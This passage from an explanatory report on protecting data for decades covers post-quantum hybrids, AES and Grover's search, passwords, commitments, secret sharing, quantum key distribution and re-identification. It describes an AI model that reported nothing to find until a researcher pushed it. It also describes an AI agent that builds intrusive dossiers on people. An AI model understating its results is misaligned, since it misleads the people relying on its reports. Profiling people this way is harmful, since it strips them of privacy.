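In the last row, the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast AI progresses, and the second method adds only six percentage points. It would add nothing if any AI that broke one method always broke the other. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The lattice papers are mildly encouraging because the same models made progress against one kind of lattice but not the other, which suggests that even strong AI does not break everything at once.

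An owner can reduce the overlap by choosing methods that rely on different problems. ML-KEM with FrodoKEM is a weak pair because a fast way to solve unstructured noisy equations would probably break both. The hybrid is therefore hardly safer than FrodoKEM alone, except that it protects against software mistakes. ML-KEM or FrodoKEM with Classic McEliece is a better pair, because the same ideas have mostly not worked against both lattices and codes. HQC could fill the same role as Classic McEliece in web connections once NIST finishes the standard.

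A shortage of unrelated hard problems limits how much security more methods can add. *Hybrid KEM in the IKEv2* (2025), a proposal for a protocol that secures private networks, explains that the protocol can add up to seven key exchanges to the original one. If eight methods were independent and each had a 47% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one would last would be above 99%, but cryptographers don't have eight unrelated problems to build them on.

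Official rules have become less of an obstacle to using hybrids. NIST's migration plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), discusses them. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan confirms a way for products with hybrid key exchange to pass the US government's tests for cryptographic products. The plan also deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

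### Making algorithms replaceable

The Review Group also recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to swap algorithms quickly. That means keeping a list of where each algorithm is used, letting a software setting choose the algorithm, and leaving room for larger keys. A hospital whose systems allow only two kilobytes for a public key can't move to FrodoKEM, which needs larger keys, without rebuilding part of them. The group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key methods with diverse designs, including less efficient ones, so that users have alternatives to switch to.

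Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or settings is more likely to expose data than the new attack is. This advice predates the December announcements, which give organisations still using RSA and elliptic curves a reason to hurry. It remains sensible for those already using ML-KEM.

If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2040, replacing it the same day will not protect a genome that a hospital uploaded in 2026. The genome will stay secret only if the other method in the hybrid encryption is still unbroken.

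## Encrypting files with a shared key, and publishing hashes

A hospital that sends genomes to a single archive can avoid relying on any public-key method. It can encrypt each file with AES-256 under a random 256-bit key, and a staff member can carry the key to the archive on a memory stick. Carrying keys by hand works well for two organisations that exchange a few large files, but it could never serve a network of a million people.

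The encrypted file can then travel over any connection. Someone who records the upload and later breaks its TLS key exchange finds only AES ciphertext. That ciphertext comes with neither a key share nor an encrypted copy of the AES key, so Shor's algorithm can't be used to recover the key.

The hospital loses that protection if it sends the AES key encrypted with the archive's RSA public key. An attacker who has copied the file and the encrypted key then only has to factor the RSA modulus, rather than search 2^256 possible AES keys. Emailing the key has much the same effect, because email encryption usually depends on public-key cryptography.

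Anthropic and OpenAI have not said outright that AES is free of the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, but their advice suggests that it is. They say that everyone can address the problem by following the NSA's steps, which replace public-key methods and leave AES in place. This would be odd advice if AES were failing. AES's absence from the NSA's list of suspect algorithms is weaker evidence, because the passage that Valsorda quotes covers only key establishment, signatures and certificates.

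A 256-bit key is only as strong as the process that generated it. ATIS (2023), a telecommunications standards group, warns that poor randomness can leave data vulnerable sooner than the key's length suggests. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to Debian Linux's encryption software meant it could generate only 32,768 different keys of each type and size, so an attacker could try them all, however long the keys were.

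### Grover's search

Without a public-key step to attack, a quantum computer has to search for the AES key. In 1996, Lov Grover found a faster way to do this. The machine holds a combination of all the possible keys, each with a number called an amplitude. Reading the machine gives one key at random, and each key's chance of appearing is the square of its amplitude.

If there are four possible keys, each starts with an amplitude of 1/2, and so a 1/4 chance of being read out. The machine tests them all against a piece of known plaintext and flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude, making it −1/2. The average amplitude is now 1/4. The machine then moves each amplitude to the same distance on the other side of that average. The wrong keys go from 1/2 to 0 and the correct one goes from −1/2 to 1, so reading the machine is certain to give the correct key.

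For larger searches, the number of steps is about 0.79 times the square root of the number of keys. Finding an AES-256 key therefore takes about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256 trials, and finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128 trials.

The second figure is less alarming than the Bitcoin network's speed makes it seem. The network computes 2^64 hashes in 17 thousandths of a second, but its machines work side by side, while each step of Grover's search has to start from the result of the one before. Jaques (2024) sets out a similar comparison that could mislead people for the same reason. A 2015 estimate suggested that an attack on AES-128 needed 2^86 quantum operations and only 2,953 qubits, and the Bitcoin network of 2024, which was slower than today's, could compute 2^86 hashes in 36 hours.

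Adding machines speeds up a quantum search much less than an ordinary one. Ten thousand ordinary computers can each take a ten-thousandth of the keys and finish 10,000 times as fast as one. Ten thousand quantum computers would finish only 100 times as fast, because the number of steps each one needs is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it searches. Finishing S times as fast takes S² machines and S times as much total computation, as Sarah D. (2024) explains for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide the search.

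In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda considers a quantum computer that performs a million sequential operations per second without error. One such machine would take about 107 million years to find an AES-128 key. Finding it within a decade would take 140 trillion machines, each with 724 error-corrected qubits. Sarah D. uses a circuit that needs about three times as many sequential operations per trial, which means ten times as many machines. The same method gives about 10^54 machines for AES-256, or thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

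NIST thinks Grover's search will quite likely give no advantage in any attack that has to finish within years or even decades. Valsorda argues that organisations should keep AES-128 and put the effort into replacing their public-key methods. That is right for a company with thousands of running systems, but for a new file that must stay secret until 2106, AES-256 takes only a little more computation and leaves a margin against a mathematical shortcut. A shortcut that saved a factor of 2^50 would reduce an attack on AES-128 to 2^78 operations, or about five minutes at the Bitcoin network's rate, while an attack on AES-256 would still take 2^206.

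### Seven rounds out of ten

AES-128 encrypts 16 bytes at a time by repeating a scrambling round ten times. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table, mixes the bytes together and combines them with bytes derived from the key. Cryptographers estimate the cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on seven-round AES that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Nasr and Carlini estimate in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts. That makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the best comparable attack, from 2013, which needed 2^99.

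Both attacks start with an enormous table of the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce. The attacker guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, uses the guess to strip those rounds away, and checks whether the remaining pattern is in the table. The 2013 attack required guessing nine bytes of key material. The model used the algebraic formula behind AES's lookup table to give each pattern a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one of those bytes. This left eight bytes to guess, which cut the number of combinations by a factor of 256. At first, computing the fingerprints took so long that it cancelled the gain, but the model found ways to compute them faster.

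A machine working at the Bitcoin network's rate could do the remaining computation in 8 to 34 days. The bigger obstacle is data, because the attacker has to get the owner's system to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing under the same secret key. That is about as much data as the world's broadband users generate in 74 billion years, and the new attack doesn't reduce this requirement. The attack also works on only seven rounds, while deployed systems use 10 for AES-128 and 14 for AES-256, so no deployed system has to change.

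Since nobody can run the full attack, Nasr and Carlini tested it on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. They also used Lean to check a proof that wrong guesses rarely produce a match.

Anthropic reports that the model ended its first runs by concluding that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it several times to look for something new and worth publishing, and within days it had found the central idea of the attack. So if a company says its model tried and failed to break a cipher, that is weak evidence unless the company also explains how hard it pushed the model.

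The same model made a much larger advance against LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^86 operations. The model's attack on the same 13 rounds recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken, but such a large improvement is a good reason to choose AES, which many more people have tried to break, for a file that has to stay secret for decades.

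### The password is usually weaker than the cipher

Most people type a password, and the software derives the 256-bit key from it. Someone who has copied the encrypted file can therefore guess passwords instead of keys, with no limit on the number of attempts.

Three words picked at random from a list of 10,000 give 10^12 possible passwords, or about 40 bits. The table compares a 40-bit password with a random key. The fast rate is 5 billionths of a second per guess, Valsorda's figure for one ordinary processor. The slow rate is half a second per guess.

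| Secret | Time per guess | One processor | 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit password | 5 billionths of a second | 92 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 40-bit password | Half a second | 17,000 years | 64 days |
| Six random words (80 bits) | Half a second | 1.6 × 10^16 years | 160 billion years |
| 256-bit random key | 5 billionths of a second | 1.8 × 10^61 years | 1.8 × 10^56 years |

The half-second delay comes from slow password hashing, a deliberately laborious calculation that the software must run on a password before testing it. The owner waits half a second to open the file, but an attacker has to repeat the calculation for every guess. In the table, this makes guessing 100 million times slower, which is equivalent to adding about 27 bits to the password. Some slow hashing functions, such as Argon2, also need a lot of memory for each guess, which reduces the advantage of specialised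 chips. The software normally adds a salt as well, a random value stored openly with the file, so that attackers can't prepare one list of results and use it against everyone.

The delay shrinks as computers improve, and the owner cannot lengthen it for a copy that someone else holds. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, a search that once took 64 days will take 92 minutes on the same budget.

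Passwords that people make up are usually much weaker than their length suggests, because people use names, dates and song lyrics, and guessing programs try those first. A language model that had read the owner's social media posts could put the most likely guesses nearer the top of the list.

For a secret that has to last decades, the owner should use a random key or at least ten random words (about 133 bits) and keep a written copy somewhere safe. If the owner loses every copy of the key, the file can't be decrypted. Splitting the key among several people can reduce this risk.

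### Proving later what someone knew

Hash functions can also prove that someone had a document, without revealing it at the time. Suppose the medical researcher wants credit for the drug result but isn't ready to publish. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, which the researcher prints in a newspaper. If a rival announces the same result a year later, the researcher can release the original file. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the hash matches the one in the newspaper.

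The hash proves that the file existed by the newspaper's date, but it doesn't prove that the researcher believed what was in it. A forecaster could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many hashes the forecaster published.

A hash can also give away a short or predictable text. If the file contains only the sentence "The drug reduces deaths by 12%", a rival can hash that sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches, without having to reverse the hash. A hospital that replaces ten-digit patient numbers with their hashes has the same problem, since one processor can hash all ten billion possible numbers in 50 seconds. AI makes longer texts easier to guess too, because a model can write thousands of plausible versions of a suspected finding.

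The researcher can prevent this by adding a random 256-bit value to the file before hashing it. A rival who guesses the right sentence still has to guess the random value, which takes up to 2^256 trials. Unlike a password's salt, this value has to stay secret until the researcher releases the file. A researcher who loses it can no longer prove that the file matches the published hash.

### Hiding and binding

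A published value of this kind is called a commitment. It should be hiding, so that nobody can learn the text from it, and binding, so that the owner cannot later substitute a different text. In 1610 Galileo tried to establish priority for a discovery about Saturn by circulating a sentence with its 37 letters scrambled. The letters hid the discovery well, but Johannes Kepler rearranged them into a sentence about two moons of Mars, so they did not bind Galileo to one message.

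No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, where "perfectly" means even against someone with unlimited computation. If a commitment is perfectly hiding, every possible text fits the published value when combined with some random number, so an owner with unlimited computation can find a random number that fits a different text. If only one text fits, the owner cannot claim a different one, but an outsider with unlimited computation can find the text by trying every combination of text and random number.

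A scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 is perfectly hiding. A toy version uses the numbers 29, 2 and 3 from the key exchange described earlier. To commit to "yes", the owner picks a random number, 11, and publishes the remainder when 2^11 × 3 is divided by 29, which is 25. To commit to "no", the owner leaves out the 3. But 2^16 also leaves a remainder of 25, so the published number could mean "yes" with 11 or "no" with 16, and no amount of computation can show which. An owner who knows that 2^5 leaves a remainder of 3 can work out both random numbers and choose later which answer to reveal. With large numbers, finding that exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which a quantum computer could solve. This would let the owner cheat but would not reveal the answer to anyone else.

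SHA-256 with a 256-bit random value does not perfectly hide a text or perfectly bind the owner to it. If the function behaves like a random one, an attacker with unlimited computation could rule out about 37% of wrong texts, because no random value would make them produce the published hash. The owner could cheat by preparing two files with the same hash before publishing it. That takes about 2^128 trials rather than 2^256, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. As Valsorda notes, this is why a hash needs 256 bits to give 128-bit security against such collisions.

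SHA-1, an older hash function, no longer prevents someone from preparing two files with the same hash. Researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, and Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview has since improved attacks on the function by a factor of less than ten. A SHA-1 hash published in 2000 is still good evidence, because to cheat now, the owner would need to find a second file that matches the published hash, which is much harder than preparing two matching files in advance.

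If a secret must stay safe even after today's cryptographic assumptions fail, its owner should favour hiding over binding. Anyone can save the published value and attack it for as long as the secret matters, and a failure of hiding reveals the text, while a failure of binding only casts doubt on the owner's proof. In 1996 Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali showed how to build a commitment from a hash function that reveals almost nothing, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Its binding depends on collisions being hard to find. This makes it a better choice than Pedersen's scheme on a 256-bit curve, whose binding may already be weak. An owner who doesn't expect to reveal the text until 2060 also needs the binding to last until then. They can renew it by publishing a new commitment to the same file before the old method fails.

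## Encryption and secret sharing that no computing power can break

A genome encrypted with AES-256 under a hand-carried key stays secret until 2106 only if nobody finds a large enough shortcut for breaking AES. Some simpler methods avoid this weakness because the data an attacker copies fits every possible file equally well. They require more resources, and people who use them carelessly lose the protection.

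### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, set out the theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Encryption has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the odds of any message. In symbols, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

P(message is m, given ciphertext c) = P(message is m).

If an attacker thinks there is a 12% chance that a patient has a certain illness, studying the ciphertext for a thousand years will not change that estimate.

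The one-time pad meets this definition. Suppose a nurse wants to send the code 2051 and shares a random four-digit pad, 4719, with the recipient. The nurse adds the digits one by one, ignoring carries, to get the ciphertext 6760, and the recipient subtracts the pad to recover 2051. For each possible message, exactly one pad produces 6760, such as 4719 for 2051 or 7871 for 9999. All 10,000 pads are equally likely, so 6760 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing whatever the message is. Seeing it therefore doesn't change how likely each message is. Computers use the same method with bits instead of decimal digits.

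The pad has to be as long as the message. Suppose the nurse and the recipient chose from only 1,000 pads. An attacker could try each one on 6760, get at most 1,000 codes, and rule out the other 9,000. Perfect secrecy therefore needs at least as many keys as possible messages. A one-gigabyte file has 2^8,000,000,000 possible contents, but at most 2^256 of them fit a given AES-256 ciphertext, and probably only one of those looks like a genome.

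Shannon's definition covers only whether an attacker can read a message. An attacker who adds 1 to the last digit of the ciphertext 6760 changes the message from 2051 to 2052 without knowing either number, so users also need an authentication tag to detect changes. Some tags are secure against unlimited computation too, and they use a little extra key. Differential privacy, which limits what published statistics reveal about any one person, also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power.

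### A terabyte of key

A terabyte archive, which holds about 1,250 genomes, needs a terabyte of random pad, while an AES-256 key fits on one line of paper. The owner has to generate the pad, guard it for as long as the data needs protection, and never use any part of it twice. *LINCOS* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2017) concludes that "nothing is gained" by using a pad for stored data, because the pad is as large as the file and needs just as much protection.

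That is true if the pad and the ciphertext are in the same building. If they are in different buildings, a thief has to rob both, but a fire in either one destroys the data. Secret sharing keeps the protection against theft and lets the data survive a fire in one building.

### Sharing a secret among several sites

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the padlocks with points on a line or curve.

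Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three sites should be able to recover it. All calculations are done modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The owner picks a random slope, 3, and gives the sites the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine a line, so any two sites can combine their shares to find the line's value at x = 0, which is the secret. For example, the shares 8 and 11 give a slope of 3, and subtracting 3 from 8 gives 5.

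A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The first site's share shows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. If the slope is 8, the secret is 0; if it is 7, the secret is 1; and so on, with one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. The owner picked the slope at random, so all 17 secrets are equally likely. This depends on using remainders, because with ordinary whole numbers the second site's share would be the secret plus an even number, and a share of 11 would reveal that the secret is odd.

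To require three shares, the owner replaces the line with a curve that has two random coefficients. With five sites and a threshold of three, the owner can still recover the secret if any two shares are destroyed, and it stays secret if any two are stolen.

Shamir intended the method mainly for protecting keys. Splitting a 256-bit AES key takes almost no computation or storage and makes the key harder to lose or steal, but anyone who has the ciphertext can still attack AES. To avoid relying on AES, the owner has to split the file itself. Each share is as large as the file, so three sites together store three terabytes for every terabyte of data.

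### Refreshing the shares

Over 80 years, a thief could rob one site in 2030 and another in 2060. To guard against this, the sites can replace their shares from time to time without changing the secret, as Shamir pointed out. They add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x. The shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 2 and 9, which lie on the line 5 + 7x. A thief who combines the first site's old share, 8, with the second site's new one, 2, gets 14 and learns nothing about the real secret. This works only if every site deletes its old shares.

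With refreshing, thieves succeed only if they rob enough sites within a single period. *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (Tasdighi and Alléaume, 2026) gives a formula for this benefit. The table applies it to a secret that has to last 80 years, assuming each site has a 2% chance of a break-in every two years.

| Sites | Shares needed | Chance of exposure with no refreshing | With refreshing every two years |
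|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 58% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.3% |

Splitting the file without refreshing the shares is slightly worse than keeping it in one place, because a thief will probably have robbed more than half the sites by the end.

The formula assumes that break-ins are independent, which is optimistic. If all the sites run the same software, one flaw can expose every share at once. If attackers have even a 0.5% chance of exploiting such a flaw in any two-year period, the chance of exposure over 80 years is 18%, however many sites there are. AI systems that quickly find software flaws make such an attack more likely, so the sites should use different software and different administrators.

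### Archives that researchers have built

POTSHARDS, a prototype from the University of California, Santa Cruz, splits each file twice instead of encrypting it (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, *POTSHARDS*, 2007). It first makes two fragments, both of which are needed to recover the file, and then splits each fragment into three shares, any two of which recover that fragment. This takes six bytes of storage for every byte of data.

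Its designers also planned for an owner who dies or loses the index of which shares belong together. Each share contains an approximate pointer that narrows the next share to a range of candidates. The owner can collect all the shares and rebuild the files by trying combinations. A thief inside one archive would have to request many wrong shares from the others, which their administrators should notice. The prototype did not refresh its shares, and Storer and colleagues admit they don't know how to stop an intrusion spread over many years.

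LINCOS, a German and Japanese system, renews its shares. It splits each file among four sites, three of which are needed to recover it, and sends the shares encrypted with one-time pads. The pads come from a quantum network in Tokyo, which supplied key at 40 kilobits a second.

| | POTSHARDS | LINCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes stored per byte of data | 6 | 4 |
| Protection of shares in transit | Ordinary encryption at best | One-time pads |
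| Measured rate for storing data | 2.9 megabytes a second with many users | 5 kilobytes a second |
| Time to store a terabyte | 4 days | 6.3 years |

In LINCOS, the owner retrieves every file and shares it out again every two years, which uses twice as much pad as storing it. Braun and colleagues calculate that, at the measured rate, the network could protect at most 158 gigabytes, or the genomes of 195 people. They expected links of one megabit a second within five years, enough to protect the genomes of almost 5,000 people.

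LINCOS also has to prove, decades later, that nobody has altered a file. Archives normally do this by having an outside service timestamp the file's hash, but a hash might eventually reveal something about the file. LINCOS timestamps perfectly hiding commitments instead and renews them every ten years. In a simulation of 100 years, the evidence for one document grew to only about 500 kilobytes. eeNews Europe's *Long term secure storage for sensitive data* reports that a Japanese hospital operator, Kochi Health Science Center, joined the project in 2017.

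Buchmann, Dessouky and colleagues (2020), in *SAFE*, call this kind of storage "prohibitively costly and impractical", partly because every pair of sites needs a secure channel for refreshing. Buchmann had himself helped design LINCOS. SAFE needs only one channel per site, because a protected area inside a single processor makes all the shares and reassembles the file. An attacker who breaks into that area while it is handling the file can steal the file without breaking into any of the sites, and researchers have defeated the protection in several such processors.

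Secret-shared data is also awkward to use because software normally has to reassemble the files to search them. *Percival* (2015) notes that reassembly creates a single point where a thief could get everything, and proposes a design for a searchable archive that addresses the problem.

Archive size is another obstacle. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, calculate that reading the 230 petabytes in CERN's archive would take more than eight months, and refreshing the shares of an archive that size would mean rewriting all of it as well. They still consider refreshed secret sharing the only approach that protects stored data for the long term against unlimited computation. The large commercial cloud services use AES instead.

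### Everlasting security and the bounded-storage model

Couriers can deliver pads to a few sites. To produce pads at a distance, two parties can aim for everlasting security, which assumes that the attacker has limited abilities during the exchange but may have unlimited computing power afterwards.

The bounded-storage model, which Ueli Maurer proposed in 1992, assumes a limit on how much the attacker can store. Suppose a transmitter broadcasts a million random numbers, and two people each save 10,000 of them, picked at random. They then publicly compare which positions they saved and find about 100 in common. They add those 100 numbers to make a key. An attacker who had room for only half the broadcast would have about a 1 in 2^100 chance of holding all 100. A faster computer built later won't help, because the numbers the attacker failed to save are gone.

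But storage is cheap. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second transmits about 394,000 terabytes in a year. Recording all of it on tape at $5.25 a terabyte would cost about $2.1 million, which a state could easily afford. Smith and colleagues say the model is overdue for a practical test, since the last one was in 2005. Newer theory has greatly widened the possible gap between what honest users and the attacker have to store, though it requires the users to exchange more messages. An owner shouldn't rely on such a system until someone has built and measured one.

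### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses physics to limit the attacker. In the best-known version, the sender transmits single particles of light, each carrying a random bit in one of two encodings picked at random. The receiver measures each particle in an encoding also picked at random. They then announce which encodings they used, but not the bits, and keep only the bits where the encodings match, which is about half of them.

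An eavesdropper has to measure the particles without knowing the encodings. About half the guesses are wrong, and measuring in the wrong encoding randomizes the bit, so about a quarter of the bits the two users keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of the bits they kept, an eavesdropper who measured every particle has about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of causing no errors among them. The users discard the bits they compared and compress the rest into a shorter key, which removes whatever an eavesdropper might have learned from measuring a few particles.

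The key is secret only if the equipment behaves as the theory assumes and each user knows who is at the other end. The users can prove who they are with post-quantum signatures, which, as in TLS, only have to resist forgery during the exchange.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) gives everlasting security only if its keys are used as a one-time pad. Many networks use it to supply AES keys instead, and Tasdighi and Alléaume argue that this adds little security, since someone who recorded the traffic can still attack AES. A hospital gets the same protection as these networks by carrying a single AES key by hand.

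Distance is also a limit, because only about one particle in 100 gets through 100 kilometres of ordinary fibre, and one in 10,000 gets through 200. Amplifiers can't help, because quantum physics forbids copying the particles. Longer networks therefore pass keys through relays, and anyone who controls a relay can read them. Geneva has a 262-kilometre network, and an 80-kilometre route in the Paris region uses two relays. Tasdighi and Alléaume assume that equipment for one link costs $100,000 to $200,000 over ten years and that fibre costs $1,000 per kilometre per year. At those prices, connecting a hospital to three archives, each 30 kilometres away, would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million over a decade.

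### Why government agencies advise against it

The NSA's objections date from October 2020, when NSA (2020) made public some guidance that it had previously kept within the government. The agency's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* page still advises against QKD for national security systems unless the technology overcomes five limitations:

- QKD does not authenticate the sender, so users need another method for that.
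- It needs special hardware and dedicated fibre or a direct line through the air, and users can't easily upgrade or patch it.
- Relays are expensive to guard and give insiders an opportunity to steal keys.
- Real equipment differs from the theory, and researchers have attacked commercial systems through the differences.
- An attacker can stop the users from getting any key just by disturbing the line.

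Britain's NCSC agrees. In *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025), it refuses to support QKD for government or military use and tells other organisations not to rely on it alone. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies see only niche uses, according to their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*. But the British government wants the industry to grow. *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), commissioned by the science ministry, DSIT, appeared on a page that praises the technology's commercial promise and repeats the NCSC's advice against using it.

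Supporters of QKD have answered these points. *Debate over QKD*, a reply to the NSA, argues that some objections are unjustified and that engineers can be expected to solve the others. *Applicability of QKD* (2023), from the vendor Terra Quantum, says that the first authentication keys can arrive with the equipment, after which the system generates its own. It also says that everlasting security makes storing recordings pointless for an attacker. Firms including BT and Toshiba joined researchers in the Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020), which welcomed an earlier, milder version of the British advice. Many of these supporters sell the equipment or receive funding to develop it.

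Supporters of quantum key distribution are right about the risk from recorded traffic. The NSA says post-quantum cryptography can provide the same confidentiality for less money, but this is true only while the post-quantum method remains unbroken, and a genome must stay secret for 80 years. The NCSC objects that authentication keys are hard to manage. That matters little for one hospital and three archives, although it is decisive for a national network.

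For a small group of sites, though, a courier is better than either side's preferred technology. A link running at the rate LINCOS achieved produces 158 gigabytes of pad a year, which fits on a memory stick. Over a very short distance, the fastest commercial links in Tasdighi and Alléaume's model would produce about 20 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. QKD makes sense mainly for sites that constantly exchange sensitive data over a short fibre and can't trust a courier. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, the French agency ANSSI accepts a similar use, as an extra layer of defence on point-to-point links. It warns against letting the expense take money from defences against today's attacks, which overwhelmingly exploit other weaknesses.

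### How proven schemes fail in use

Venona, the American effort to read Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, exploited the best-known failure of the one-time pad. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook and then added numbers from a pad. In 1942, under wartime pressure, the pad makers printed tens of thousands of pages twice.

Suppose the nurse reuses the pad 4719 to send a second code, 2630, producing the ciphertext 6349. An eavesdropper subtracts 6349 from 6760, digit by digit without borrowing, and gets 0421. Subtracting 2630 from 2051 in the same way also gives 0421, because the pad cancels out. Anyone who guesses one of the codes can therefore calculate the other. Real messages often contain names and stock phrases that make such guesses possible.

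The Americans still had to reconstruct the codebook, which took years. In late 1946 Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. By the time the project ended in 1980, codebreakers had read all or part of about 3,000 telegrams. They never broke the messages whose pad pages the Soviets had used only once.

Poor randomness does similar damage. A program that expands a 128-bit starting value into a terabyte of pad can produce at most 2^128 different pads, so its output gives only computational security. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (Schneier on Security, 1992) warns that secret sharing has the same weakness. In the example with remainders on division by 17, suppose faulty software picks only slopes from 0 to 3. Anyone with the first site's share, 8, can then narrow the secret to 5, 6, 7 or 8.

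Shareholders can also cooperate against the owner. Storer and colleagues deliberately allowed this so that the archives could rebuild a file for someone with a legal right to it. A court with authority over enough sites could therefore order them to hand over their shares. A dishonest site can supply a false share. If the third site in the example gives 15 instead of 14, combining it with 8 produces 13, and the arithmetic gives no sign that the answer is wrong. Practical systems attach signatures or other checks to each share.

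An attacker can sometimes learn part of a file from only part of each share. If software splits the file by combining it with random bits, as POTSHARDS does in its first step, an attacker who has the last bit of every share can work out the last bit of the file. Smith and colleagues note that Shamir's scheme is also vulnerable to some leaks of this kind, and that nobody has yet tested leak-resistant versions in archives.

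Sending the shares over TLS is the easiest mistake. If the hospital uploads three shares that way, an attacker who records the uploads and later breaks two of the key exchanges can recover the file. Refreshing the shares doesn't help, because the two recorded shares belong to the same set. Of the eight systems and services that Smith and colleagues compare, only LINCOS protects data against unlimited computation both in transit and in storage.

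Couriers can solve this without a quantum network. If any two of the three shares are enough to recover the secret, the hospital can send one share over the internet and deliver the other two by hand, because someone who records the upload gets only one share. But that attacker then needs to steal a share from only one other site before the next refresh.

### When the cost is justified

For a modest archive, storage is a small part of the cost, and the larger expense is paying independent organisations to guard the shares and refresh them for decades. At the cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year, three shares of a terabyte cost about $2,900 over 80 years, compared with $970 for a single copy, though most archives keep several copies anyway. For an exabyte, which is a million times as much data, the two additional shares would cost $24 million a year, and refreshing might never keep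 up.

Compared with AES-256 and a hand-carried key, secret sharing adds protection against one event, a mathematical shortcut that breaks AES. That seems less likely than a break-in at a hospital. Secret sharing is therefore worth paying for when the data is small, rarely used and harmful to expose for a lifetime, such as a set of genomes or a list of confidential sources, and when the owner can find sites that will stay independent. It makes little sense for records that doctors open every day, because a thief can take the plaintext from a doctor's computer.

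An owner who does pay to split a file among several sites should encrypt it with AES-256 first. An attacker would then have to steal shares from enough sites and also get the AES key or break the cipher, and the sites couldn't read the file even if they all cooperated. The owner has to keep copies of the AES key, since losing it would make the file unreadable, and has to store them away from those sites. A hospital that can't find three organisations it trusts to stay separate for 80 years would do better to keep the AES-encrypted file whole and guard its key well.

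## Releasing data about people without revealing who they are

Splitting genomes among guarded archives protects patients but also stops anyone from learning from the data. Medical researchers need records they can read, so hospitals have to change the data they share to let researchers study patients without identifying them.

### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names, addresses and patient numbers can still leave people identifiable, because a combination of ordinary attributes can be unique to one person. People under 80 have about 29,000 possible birth dates, and adding sex makes about 58,000 combinations. If 10,000 people live in a postcode area and their birth dates are spread evenly, about 84% of them have a combination that is unique in that area. Anyone with a list of names, postcodes, birth dates and sexes can match those people to their records.

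In the 1990s, Massachusetts released state employees' hospital records without names. Latanya Sweeney found the record of the governor, William Weld, by using the voter roll for the city of Cambridge, which cost $20. Six voters had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's postcode area. Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%.

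Film ratings can identify people too. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings from nearly half a million unnamed subscribers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that an attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates could pick out the right record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They also matched two subscribers to public reviews on the film site IMDb.

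Data owners used to answer that such a match might be a coincidence, because a release normally covers only a sample of the population and someone outside the sample may have the same attributes. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye published a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when most people are missing from the data. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. That figure is a model estimate, and an attacker first has to learn the 15 attributes, which used to take a lot of work.

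AI agents have made it cheap to profile people. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers estimated that a typical dossier would have taken a person 30 hours. One dossier contained a home address that the agent had worked out from a family's email domain.

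### Matching people by what they write

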